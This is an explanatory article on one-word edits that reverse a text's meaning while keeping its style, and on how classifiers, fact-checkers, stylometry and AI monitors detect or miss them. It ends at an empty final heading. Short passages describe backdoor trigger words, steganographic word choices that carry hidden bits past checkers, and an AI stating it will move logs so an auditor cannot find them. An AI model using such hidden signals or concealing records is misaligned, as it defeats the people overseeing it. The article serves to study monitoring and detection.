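# Small edits that reverse the meaning of a text but keep its style, and what they show about monitoring AI

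## What a meaning-changing edit is, and who might catch it

A meaning-changing edit alters a few words of a text, and so changes whether the text is true or what its writer claims to intend, but leaves the rest as it was. The simplest example is adding "not" to a sentence. Logicians have studied negation since Aristotle, but interest in small edits as a practical problem is recent and comes mostly from computing. Fact-checkers face false articles that copy true ones almost word for word. Researchers make small edits to test whether software understands what it reads. And as language models (AI systems that generate text by predicting the next word) are used for more work, their developers want people or programs to monitor them, which raises the question of whether a monitor would notice one wrong word in otherwise normal text.

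### Six edits to one sentence

Suppose this invented news item is true: "Norwood has sued Calvex for $12 million, and all of the firm's clinics may close." Norwood is a town, Calvex runs clinics, and nobody else in the story has sued anyone. Every clinic is at risk, but none is certain to close and no court has ordered a closure. Each edit below changes one or two of the item's 15 words.

| Edit | Change | Words changed | Truth value afterwards |
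|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "has sued" becomes "has not sued" | 1 | False |
| Number | "$12 million" becomes "$15 million" | 1 | False |
| Name | "Norwood" becomes "Eastwood" | 1 | False |
| Quantifier | "all of the firm's clinics" becomes "some of the firm's clinics" | 1 | Still true |
| Who did what to whom | "Calvex has sued Norwood" | 2 | False |
| Modal | "may close" becomes "must close" | 1 | False |

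The quantifier edit differs from the others because the edited sentence remains true. If all the clinics may close, then some of them may, although most readers will take "some" to mean "not all". Philosophers call such a suggestion an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives the example of "Some men are bald", which suggests, without stating it, that some men are not. The reverse edit, from "some" to "all", can easily make a true sentence false. Similarly, whatever must happen may happen, so weakening "must" to "may" tends to keep a sentence true, while strengthening "may" to "must" can make it false.

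An edit can change the wording of a passage without making it false, which is easy to overlook, even for researchers who make such edits. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, edits passages to make them assert something false. One edit does this by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. Another changes "over 13,000 miles" to "over 3,000 miles", but the new claim is still true if the original was, because anything over 13,000 miles is also over 3,000. An edit can also change how a number is written without changing its value. *NumPert* (2025), a test of fact-checking models, includes harmless changes such as "12" to "twelve" alongside harmful ones such as "12" to "fifteen".

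Replacing "may" with "must" often changes the kind of claim a sentence makes as well as its degree of certainty. Linguists distinguish epistemic modality, which concerns how likely something is on the evidence, from deontic modality, which concerns what rules permit or require. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) cites figures for mostly written American English in which "may" is epistemic 83 percent of the time and "must" has a non-epistemic sense, such as obligation, 84 percent of the time. A reader of the news item would therefore probably take "may close" as a forecast and "must close" as a report of an order. They could check the forecast by looking at the company's situation, and the order by looking for whoever issued it.

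An edit that would make a true claim false may not make a false claim true. If the town had sued for $10 million, changing "$12 million" to "$15 million" would replace one falsehood with another. *NumPert* leaves false claims out of its truth-reversing edits for a related reason. A claim can be false in several ways at once, so correcting one error may not make it true. Negation, however, turns true claims false and false claims true, provided that it applies to the whole claim. "May close" and "may not close" can both be true of the same clinic, because "not" applies only to "close".

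The hardest kind of edit to catch depends on the task. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each model picked which of two nearly identical English sentences was closer to a translation of the original. The models did best on negation and worse on swapped roles, antonyms, and general terms in place of specific ones ("bird" for "penguin"). They also did worse on longer texts. On one dataset, scores fell by an average of 15.4 percent from single sentences to paragraphs, although only one sentence in the paragraph differed.

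Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MedFabric*, found negation the hardest kind of edit to detect. They had a language model change one small fact in each of 646 medical answers, for instance changing mortality in patients "with" head injuries to mortality in patients "without" them. A detector that could consult evidence caught 58.8 percent of the flipped negations, 76.5 percent of the changed numbers and 82.4 percent of the reversed directions, such as "lower" for "higher". Reversed directions make up only 3 percent of the collection, about twenty pairs, so it is uncertain that they are the easiest to catch. The paper's explanation for the low rate on negations is plausible. Flipping a negation leaves every content word in place, and those words still match the evidence. The embedding models' task was easier because they were given both versions, one of which contained an extra "not".

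### Truth value, intent, style and edit distance

A statement's truth value is whether it is true or false, given the facts or a stated source. Gottlob Frege established the term in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* (2010) describes negation as a function that turns the True into the False and vice versa.

Truth value does not capture every difference in meaning. "Open the valve" and "Do not open the valve" are neither true nor false, but confusing them could kill someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* separates the content of an utterance from its force. "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" have the same content, but the speaker asserts it in the first, asks about it in the second and commands it in the third. Here, "expressed intent" means an utterance's force and any purpose its words state. It is a property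 of the text, so it can differ from the writer's private intent.

Style means measurable habits of wording and syntax that do not depend on whether the content is true, such as average sentence length or how often a writer uses "which". Adding one "not" barely changes any of these measurements. Schuster, Shah and colleagues showed in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) that this is a problem for stylometry, which infers a text's author, origin or honesty from its style.

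Edit distance is the smallest number of word or character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Changing "may" to "must" takes one word edit or three character edits.

The number of words an edit changes can be unrelated to how much it changes the meaning. "Every clinic that Calvex runs could shut, and the company faces a $12 million lawsuit from Norwood" is 15 word edits away from the original news item, as many edits as the original has words, and it reports the same facts. "Norwood has not sued Calvex" is one edit away and reports the opposite. The same happens in ordinary editing, as in the Wikipedia revisions that Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) collected for *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. One editor replaced "stringent" with "drastic" and "seriousness" with "severity", and no fact changed. Another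 updated a sales figure from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, and claims about those sales changed from true to false. Annotators reviewed 304,671 revised sentences that a classifier had picked out as likely to contain factual changes, and found such changes in only 35 percent of them.

### Cases that strain the definition

The first complication is double negation, which cancels out in classical logic but often doesn't in English. "Happy" and "unhappy" are contraries, meaning that they cannot both be true of someone but can both be false. (Contradictories, such as "happy" and "not happy", leave no middle ground.) Replacing "happy" with "not unhappy" therefore keeps a true statement true, but it can make a false one true if the person is neither happy nor unhappy. So the same edit can count as meaning-changing in one situation and not in another. This is awkward, but it follows from tying the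 definition to truth value, and simply counting negation words would be worse. Schuster, Shah and colleagues found that the added negation changed the meaning in only 60 percent of the altered news articles that human readers had taken for real. The choice of negation word also matters. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) checks by program that its paired prompts differ by exactly the intended edit, but still warns that "never", unlike "not", can introduce a reference to time.

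Some statements mislead without being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) describes a case in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. An edit that replaced a franker true answer with Mary's would not be a meaning-changing edit in the sense used here, and neither is the change from "all" to "some" in the news item. Catching such edits takes a different comparison. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the impression that a headline and picture create with the impression that the full article supports.

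Similarly, deleting everything after "million" in the news item does not count as a meaning-changing edit, because what remains is true, whereas deleting a "not" usually does. The traditional definition of lying also excludes omissions, since a lie requires a statement, though some philosophers count withholding information in order to deceive as lying. The Wikipedia study is more inclusive and treats a revision as a factual edit if some claim loses the support it had, even when the new version neither supports nor contradicts that claim.

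The last case is an edit to a stated purpose. "I will move the logs so that the auditor can find them" becomes "I will move the logs so that the auditor cannot find them". A record of events would fit both sentences, since the logs move either way. The edit still changes the meaning because it reverses the stated intent, and if the sentence comes from an AI system, "cannot" may be the most important word in the file.

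### What a detector has to go on

A detector that has just the text can check only whether a claim is plausible, or consistent with the rest of the text and with its background knowledge. If it also has a source, it can compare the claim with that source, which helps only if the source is the right one. If it has an earlier version of the text, it can find the changed words mechanically, but it must still decide whether the change matters.

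If a language model wrote the text, there are two more kinds of evidence. One is the model's internal activity, the numbers that the network computes to produce each word. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares this activity for true claims and for false counterparts that differ by a negation, a quantity or a substituted detail. True and false claims are mixed together along the directions in which the activity varies most, and they separate only along directions in which it varies less. The other is the model's actions, such as the commands it runs, the files it changes and the answer it submits.

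A monitor is a person or model that reads another model's reasoning, actions or output and flags problems. It can read the reasoning because many models write it out before they answer, in a text researchers call the chain of thought. Reading this text takes effort, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that preserving it is worth that effort only if a monitor does materially better with it than with actions alone.

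### Measuring detection

Schuster, Shah and colleagues gave human readers New York Times articles, some of them with one negation removed and another added, and highlighted the negations. The readers recognized 91 percent of the real articles and 59 percent of the altered ones. Suppose that readers with the same skill went through 1,000 articles, of which 100 were altered:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
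|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 59 | 41 | 100 |
| Real | 81 | 819 | 900 |

Recall is the share of altered articles that the readers flag, 59 of 100, or 0.59. The false-positive rate is the share of real articles that they flag by mistake, 81 of 900, or 0.09. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 59 of 140, or 0.42. Precision depends heavily on how common the edits are: with 100 altered and 100 real articles, the same readers would reach 0.87. (Many studies also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or macro F1, its average over the two classes.)

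These readers' plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 0.88. A reader who never flagged anything would score higher, at 0.90. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of altered articles flagged and the share of real articles passed. On that measure, these readers score 0.75, and a reader who never flagged anything would score 0.50.

Idle detectors do occur in practice. In Li and colleagues' test, the model LLaVA-7B labeled every news preview "not misleading". Half of the previews were misleading, so its accuracy was 0.50 and the failure was obvious. When most items have the same label, overall accuracy can hide a failure. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) uses a Spanish collection in which 95.8 percent of claims are false. Among claims with changed values, 553 went from true to false and 5,578 were already false. Training on altered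 claims raised accuracy on the 553 from 73.71 to 97.07 percent, but accuracy on the two groups combined rose by only 2.45 points.

Many detectors give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. AUC measures performance across all thresholds, as the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered text scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Wikipedia study, edit distance used as a detector of factual changes had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.92 for the best trained model. The size of an edit is thus a weak clue in ordinary revisions, and it is no help when someone keeps every edit to one word.

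### Three different things that can change

In all the cases so far, the edit changes what the text means. Replacing "close" with "shut" in the news item leaves its truth value and expressed intent the same. But if someone has trained a model to write flawed code whenever "shut" appears in its instructions, the edit changes the model's response. "Shut" is then a backdoor trigger, an input feature that sets off a hidden behavior, and finding it requires examining the model as well as the sentence.

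Or suppose two parties have agreed that "close" stands for 0 and "shut" for 1. The sentence now carries one bit of a secret message, which only a recipient who knows the agreement can read. This is steganography, and it need not change the meaning of the text or any other model's response to it. A fact-checker with a perfect source would correctly pass both versions of the sentence, since both are true. A search for triggers or hidden messages could also be correct to clear "Norwood has not sued Calvex", since a reversed meaning is neither.

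## Too sensitive or not sensitive enough: two opposite errors

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as "true" and "false". When someone edits an input slightly, a classifier can wrongly change its verdict when the correct answer has not changed, or wrongly keep its verdict when the correct answer has changed. Most research on attacks against classifiers concerns the first error. Edits that change a text's meaning test for the second.

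### Two definitions

Let f(x) be the classifier's verdict on an input x, and let O(x) be the correct label, as given by an "oracle", an imaginary judge who is always right. In experiments, people usually serve as the oracle. Suppose the classifier gets x right, so that f(x) = O(x), and a small edit then turns x into x′.

| Error | Verdict | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive sensitivity | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | O(x′) = O(x) |
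| Excessive invariance | f(x′) = f(x) | O(x′) ≠ O(x) |

An input that produces excessive sensitivity is an adversarial example in the usual sense. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for an input that produces excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). Chen, Ji and Evans gave the two kinds the more memorable names "fickle" and "obstinate" in *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022).

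Suppose a fact-checking classifier correctly labels "Norwood has sued Calvex" true. If it labels "Norwood has filed suit against Calvex" false, it is too sensitive. If it labels "Norwood has not sued Calvex" true, it is too invariant. But as Jacobsen and colleagues point out, the same wrong label can be either error, depending on the starting point. If "Norwood has not sued Calvex" was instead a rewording of "Norwood never sued Calvex", which the classifier had correctly labeled false, then labeling it true is excessive sensitivity. A test for excessive invariance therefore needs contrastive pairs, which are nearly identical texts whose correct labels differ.

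### A 3 that becomes a 5

The 2018 study showed that the content of almost any image could be replaced without changing a network's output, a list of probabilities for 1,000 categories. It attributed this largely to the standard training objective, which a network can satisfy by using a few features that predict the label well and ignoring other relevant ones.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) then argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training a classifier to resist small changes can make it more invariant than it should be. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), much the same team, tested this more fully on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In one example, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but overly invariant classifiers still label it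 a 3. To make such images, a program took a digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit, and copied over parts of the difference. Forty people labeled the results, and for 55 of 100 images, at least 70 percent of the labelers agreed on a new digit.

An ordinary classifier matched people's labels on 80 percent of the images that people now saw as a different digit. Five classifiers designed to resist small changes matched them on only 27 to 58 percent, and the three that best resisted this kind of change did worst.

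Another classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for 87 percent of the test images, its verdict would stay correct as long as no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof is valid, but it defines "correct" as matching the image's original label. Within the same limit, the classifier's labels matched people's on 63 percent of the automatically altered images and 12 percent of the images that a researcher had altered by hand.

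### Why training for stability can backfire

Suppose developers train a classifier to give every input within a distance ε of a training example the same verdict as that example. For each example, let ε* be the distance to the nearest input with a different correct label.

If ε is larger than ε*, the protected zone includes that differently labeled input, and a classifier that meets the requirement gets it wrong. If ε is smaller, the classifier can get it right, but the requirement doesn't keep the verdict stable for any inputs farther away than ε* that still have the original label. When such inputs exist, no single ε rules out both errors. Tramèr and colleagues call this distance-oracle misalignment.

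A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. If a measure always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone could classify a new input by copying the label of the nearest labeled example.

This argument does not fully explain the digit experiments. Classifiers trained with an ε of 0.2 were also more invariant than an untrained one to changes of 0.3 or more, so the training had some effect beyond the range it was meant to protect.

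Ordinary tests can miss the problem because they rarely contain two very similar inputs with different labels. In the digit collection, for example, the number of bright pixels helps predict whether an image shows an 8, although it has little to do with what makes a figure an 8. Small changes hardly affect that number, so a classifier can rely on it and appear accurate and stable. In the 2019 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier that is perfectly stable but useless because it gives every input the same label.

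### From pixels to words

The same argument applies to text if distance is measured by the number of changed words. Suppose a classifier must give the same verdict to every text within two word changes of "Norwood has sued Calvex". "Norwood has not sued Calvex" is one change away, and "Calvex has sued Norwood" is two. The original is true and the other two are false, but all three must get the same verdict, so the classifier is wrong about either the original or its negation. Its accuracy on such pairs is exactly 50 percent, however good it is at everything else. A rewording of the full news item that takes 15 word edits falls outside the limit, so the classifier may wrongly treat it as a different story.

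If small edits could never change the verdict on a text, every text would need the same verdict, because a series of small edits can turn any text into any other. Real systems instead calculate a separate limit for each text on how much it can be edited without changing the verdict, and that limit can be zero.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *CERT-ED*. It deletes most of a text's words at random, classifies what is left, repeats this thousands of times and takes the most common result. If each word has a 90 percent chance of deletion, an added "not" is missing from nine in ten fragments, so it can't shift the vote much. With six edits, 53 percent of the fragments (0.9 to the sixth power) still contain none of them, which is just enough to guarantee the same result if the original vote was unanimous.

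The median limit was six word changes on one collection of unreliable news, eight on another, and two on movie reviews. Accuracy was lower than an unprotected classifier's by about one and two points on the news collections and by five on the reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell more on the reviews because their sentiment is more likely to depend on single words such as "not".

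A limit of six would cover every one-word and two-word edit to the Norwood item. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the label means. If the classifier is meant to identify the kind of outlet that published an article, adding "not" doesn't change the correct label, and users should want a stable verdict. (A watermark, a statistical signal that marks a text as machine-generated, should likewise survive some editing.) But if users take "real" to mean "true", the guarantee means the classifier will miss the edit.

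Edit distance is still used to measure how similar two texts are. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, consider it a good description of the changes that a text classifier should withstand. They guarantee that a classifier's verdict will not change under one or two character edits. This is reasonable for sorting news by topic, one of their tests, because a story about a lawsuit stays on the same topic even if it is edited to deny that the lawsuit happened. It would be a mistake for checking facts, because one character edit turns "now" into "not" or "$12 million" into "$15 million".

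### Paraphrases and near-synonyms

Training a model to give the same verdict on paraphrases need not cause this trade-off, because texts that mean the same thing have the same correct label. *Position* (2026), which argues for making language models more consistent, limits the goal to prompt changes that preserve the meaning of the request, however many words they affect. Models also have plenty of room to improve. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that for up to 23 percent of questions, paraphrasing changed whether a model's answer was correct.

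Training requires actual paraphrases, but software that swaps words for supposed synonyms often changes the meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes one that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a review. A classifier that changes its verdict after that swap is working correctly. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people asked about swaps from several such attacks tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning.

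Chen and colleagues tested whether training on synonyms makes classifiers miss antonyms. The classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An attack with synonyms succeeded if it changed a correct verdict, and an attack with one antonym succeeded if the verdict stayed the same. The table gives the attacks' success rates against RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, so lower is better in both columns.

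| Training | Antonym attacks that succeeded | Synonym attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 31% |
| A2T (synonyms only) | 57% | 20% |
| SAFER (synonyms only) | 67% | 10% |
| Balanced (synonyms and antonyms) | 33% | 28% |

SAFER made the model much more stable under synonyms but more likely to miss antonyms. A2T improved stability less, with almost no increase in missed antonyms. When the attack added or removed a "not", SAFER's trade-off appeared in a task about duplicate questions, but there was no significant trade-off in the task described above. So training for stability can cause excessive invariance in text, but doesn't always. The way SAFER substitutes synonyms may partly explain its trade-off, since it takes them from words with similar embeddings and can swap any number of words in a sentence.

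Balanced training reduced both errors compared with ordinary training. It teaches the model to represent a sentence and its synonym version similarly, and the antonym version differently. But it gives up most of the stability that SAFER gained.

More recent work has applied paraphrase training to larger models. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that this training makes small language models about as consistent as much larger ones. It measures consistency by how much accuracy varies between versions of a question. A model that always chose the same answer would score perfectly, so the measure has to be read alongside accuracy and preferably also a test with edits that change the meaning.

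Language models can be too invariant even without such training. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models 50 well-known programming problems and flipped decisive words, such as "max" to "min". They then ran the models' code on the tests for the original problem, where a pass meant that the model had ignored the edit. Only 54 percent of the answers failed the original tests, and versions of the models that reason before answering did no better. When they instead deleted most of a problem's text, the models still solved the original problem 85 percent of the time, presumably because they recognized it.

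The 54 percent includes answers that were wrong for other reasons, since the models also failed about a tenth of the unedited problems. But the prompt still contained the original function name. A name like "maxProfit" conflicts with a request for the minimum, and following the name may be a reasonable guess at what the user wants. With a neutral name, 66 percent of the answers failed the old tests. All six models date from the first half of 2025, and current ones program much better, so the numbers are probably out of date.

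### Contrast sets

If ordinary test data contain few contrastive pairs, one solution is to write some. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts do this for ten existing datasets. The experts, mostly the datasets' creators, listed the skills each dataset was supposed to test, then picked test items and changed each one slightly, usually so that the correct answer changed. For example, they changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked as a NASA astronaut", which reverses the order of two events. They did not choose edits based on whether they fooled a model, because that would have tailored the test to one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 took 17 to 50 hours.

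An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every member right, including the original. A classifier that ignores the edit in a "not" pair scores 50 percent on accuracy but zero on consistency.

The models, which were at or near the state of the art in 2020, did worse on the edited items in all ten datasets. Here are five of them:

| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
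|---|---|---|---|
| Is a movie review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Is a sentence true of two photos? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |

The first two columns of scores give percent accuracy, except in the last row, which gives F1. Consistency is hard to compare between tasks, partly because models have more chances to fail on a larger set. The edited items were only slightly harder for people. In the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves on items others had written, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

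A model that does well on contrast sets may still fail on edits that nobody thought to include. A typical set contains between one and five edits, while a 15-word sentence has about 750,000 one-word replacements if the vocabulary has 50,000 words. A model that fails a set is wrong somewhere near the original item, but one that passes may be wrong nearby too. Consistency, the share of sets a model passes, is therefore an upper bound on the share of items around which it gets everything right, apart from sampling error. Because most of the edits change the correct answer, contrast sets reveal little about excessive sensitivity, and testing for it requires harmless edits as well.

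### Training on edited pairs

The same kind of editing can produce training data. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers 65 cents per text to revise movie reviews, making positive ones negative and negative ones positive. The workers had to keep each review coherent and make no unnecessary changes. They also revised sentence pairs for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The whole project cost $10,778.

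The method works by breaking accidental links between words and labels. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative label and "romantic" a positive one. The workers usually had no reason to change such words, so in the combined data each word appears about equally often with both labels and no longer helps predict the label.

A simple classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80 percent of the original test reviews right but only 51 percent of the revised ones, about the same as guessing. After training on the revised reviews as well, it got 84 percent of the original test reviews and 87 percent of the revised ones right. Doubling the original training data instead raised its score on the revised reviews to only 54 percent.

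The results for sentence pairs support the same point more strongly. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 54 percent on pairs with a revised first sentence after training on 500,000 original pairs, and 65 percent after training on 8,300 pairs, most of them revised. But on original pairs, BERT scored 74 percent after training on the smaller mixed set, compared with 78 percent after training on the same number of original pairs and 90 percent after training on all 500,000.

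Some of these gains could come from the classifiers learning the workers' habits, since the same pool of workers revised the texts for both training and testing. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77 percent of the time, so such habits exist. But the classifiers also improved on texts the workers never touched. BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews was 89 percent, up from 85 percent when it was trained on the same amount of original data, and most of the other classifiers and review sources showed gains too.

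*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a similar method to train reward models against both errors. These models score a language model's answers during its training. In some pairs of answers, the two differ mainly in one quality that matters, and the reward model must learn to prefer the better one. In others, both answers are irrelevant to the question and the correct verdict is a tie. These ties teach the reward model that features such as bullet points do not make an answer better on their own.

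A model can learn only the differences that its edited pairs contain. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyzes cases where several features determine the correct label but the edits change only a few of them, which can easily happen if workers fall back on simple patterns. For example, a model trained mostly on edits that add or delete "not" may learn very little about wrong numbers.

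## Why writing style says little about truth

A detector can check a text's style for signs of dishonesty instead of learning from edited pairs. This approach relies on an old and influential idea that people write differently when they are trying to deceive. If they do, a detector could recognize a false article without any information about its subject. The idea has some support for lies that people write themselves, but it fails when a program changes a word or two in an honest reporter's article.

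### Style as a lie detector

The idea comes from forensic psychology. In 1967 the psychologist Udo Undeutsch proposed that memories of real experiences differ in content and quality from imagined events. Forensic examiners turned this hypothesis into checklists for judging testimony, and computer scientists later looked for similar signs in written text. They found words and grammatical patterns that were more common in deceptive writing. The reasoning is that liars have to invent details an honest witness would remember, and that invention leaves traces in the wording that a program can learn to recognize.

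Even in news written by people, style was a better guide to partisanship than to truth. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,627 articles from nine political publishers. BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked the articles claim by claim. Features such as common words, parts of speech and readability scores separated extremely partisan news from mainstream news fairly well, with an F1 of 0.78, but separated false news from real news with an F1 of only 0.46. Nearly all the false articles came from the partisan publishers, so a detector of partisan style would catch most of them, but it would also flag the 458 of those publishers' 801 articles that were mostly true.

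Schuster and colleagues argued that the premise fails altogether for language models, because a model produces true and false sentences in the same way, by predicting the next word, while a person who lies is doing something different from a person who reports. Small edits are a simpler counterexample, since almost every word of the altered article, and therefore its style, comes from the original reporter.

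### Two negations in a newspaper article

Schuster and colleagues tested this on New York Times articles like the ones described earlier, deleting or adding two, six or ten negations in each. A program chose at random which negations to delete. To add one where it would sound natural, the program picked 100 random positions and used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to calculate the probability of a negation at each position and the probability of the next word following it. It chose the position where the product of the two probabilities was highest.

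The program always deleted as many negations as it added. Otherwise the altered articles would have contained more negations on average, and a detector could have done well by counting them. The changes in meaning could still be large. In the original version of one article, a nominee for US education secretary "did not know" the difference between two ways of assessing schools. After six edits, she did know it, and her suggestion that some school officials should be allowed guns, in case of grizzly bears, had become a suggestion that they should not.

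The detector was Grover, a 2019 model that can write and classify news articles. The researchers trained it further on examples of altered and unaltered articles so that it could learn to recognize this attack.

| Edits per article | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 65% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

With two edits, Grover did little better than chance. Ten edits made it more cautious than six did, but no more accurate overall. Without the extra training, it did very badly throughout.

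People did better than Grover on the articles with two edits, with an F1 of 0.74 against 0.53. But the highlighting showed them where to look, and they judged only about 100 articles.

"Fake" here meant only that the program had edited the article. Many of the added negations that people missed did not change the meaning, which makes the human result hard to interpret. This doesn't explain Grover's poor result, because detecting any sign of editing would have counted as correct, whether or not the meaning had changed, and Grover mostly failed to do so.

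Grover is an old model, and a current one might well detect that a sentence about grizzly bears makes no sense in its context. But it would do so using the sentence's meaning and background knowledge about the world, so its success would not show that style is evidence of truth.

### Who wrote a text and whether it is true

Grover can learn to detect small changes to an article, so its failure had another cause. When the researchers had GPT-2 continue human-written articles, Grover learned to tell the extended articles from untouched ones with 95 percent accuracy, even when GPT-2 had added only one sentence. Without training on examples of this attack, its accuracy on articles with one added sentence was 37 percent.

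Another experiment used the same kind of text to study both origin and truth. The researchers took CNN articles with a question about each, removed the sentence that best matched the answer, and had Grover write an answer at the end. They threw out the nonsensical answers and labeled the rest true or false. In one article, about a dispute over Argentine grain taxes, the president appealed for dialogue and respect. The question was who had made the appeal, and Grover's answer named one of her opponents.

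The detector was 83 percent accurate at telling machine-written answers from human-chosen ones and 71 percent accurate at telling true machine-written answers from false ones. Some of that 71 percent came from answer length, because an answer was labeled false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer. A classifier that used only length was 56 percent accurate, and the detector's accuracy fell to 62 percent on false answers of up to ten words.

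One volunteer who judged the answers without outside help had an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. Another, who could look things up, reached 0.84. These numbers are rough because each condition had only one person, but it makes sense that checking the facts helps.

Whether a person or a machine wrote a text does not determine whether it is true. A perfect provenance detector would flag accurate earnings reports that a company wrote with a language model and pass lies that a person wrote by hand. Treating machine-written news as suspect was reasonable when few honest publishers used language models, but it becomes less reasonable as more of them do. Provenance detection can also fail on small edits. In the New York Times experiment, the altered articles were the only ones a machine had changed, so Grover's 53 percent is also its score for detecting machine involvement.

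### The most a style detector can achieve

A simple bound explains why better training could not have helped much if Grover had only style to go on. Let P be the distribution of some set of style features among unaltered articles, and Q their distribution among altered ones. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set A of feature values:

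TV(P, Q) = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

A detector that uses only these features amounts to a choice of which feature values to flag. If it flags the values in A, its recall is Q(A) and its false-positive rate is P(A). With equal numbers of altered and unaltered articles, its accuracy is

½ Q(A) + ½ (1 − P(A)) = ½ + ½ (Q(A) − P(A)).

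The last bracket can't exceed the total variation distance, so

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(P, Q).

Statisticians know this result as Le Cam's lemma. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) gives it in terms of errors: the smallest possible sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate is 1 − TV(P, Q). The best detector flags an article whenever its features are at least as probable among altered articles as among unaltered ones. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies the lemma to telling machine-written text from human writing. (A watermark deliberately increases the distance between marked and unmarked text, but not between true and false text.)

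Deleting one "not" and adding another leaves the number of words and the number of negations unchanged. For a detector that uses only those two features, the distance is 0 and the best possible accuracy is 50 percent. Suppose the edits also make awkward phrases more common, so that they appear in 10 percent of altered articles and 4 percent of unaltered ones. If nothing else differs, the distance is 0.06 and the best possible accuracy is 53 percent, which happens to be what Grover achieved.

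Grover's score doesn't prove that no detector could do better. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) explains that a detector's results give only a lower bound on the distance between two groups, here the altered and unaltered articles. The bound is the share of altered articles the detector flags plus the share of unaltered articles it passes, minus 1. For Grover with two edits, that is 0.52 + 0.54 − 1, or 0.06. For the human readers, it is 0.59 + 0.91 − 1, or 0.50. So even allowing for the small sample, the full texts of the altered and unaltered articles were much easier to tell apart than Grover's results suggest. The readers presumably noticed that some of the highlighted sentences made no sense or contradicted the rest of the article.

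### When altered articles are rare

An accuracy of 53 percent seems slightly useful only because half the articles were altered. Suppose instead that 1 percent are altered, or 100 out of 10,000. With two edits, Grover's recall was 0.52 and its false-positive rate was about 0.46. The table also includes the human readers and Grover with ten edits, where its false-positive rate was about 0.17.

| Detector | Altered articles flagged | Real articles flagged | Precision |
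|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 2 edits | 52 of 100 | 4,554 of 9,900 | 1.1% |
| Grover, 10 edits | 47 of 100 | 1,683 of 9,900 | 2.7% |
| Human readers, 2 edits | 59 of 100 | 891 of 9,900 | 6.2% |

An editor checking every article Grover flagged would have to read 4,606 articles to find 52 altered ones. Picking articles at random would find altered ones at nearly the same rate, 1 percent, so Grover saves almost no work. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 46 percent to about 0.5 percent.

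### False news in a reputable style

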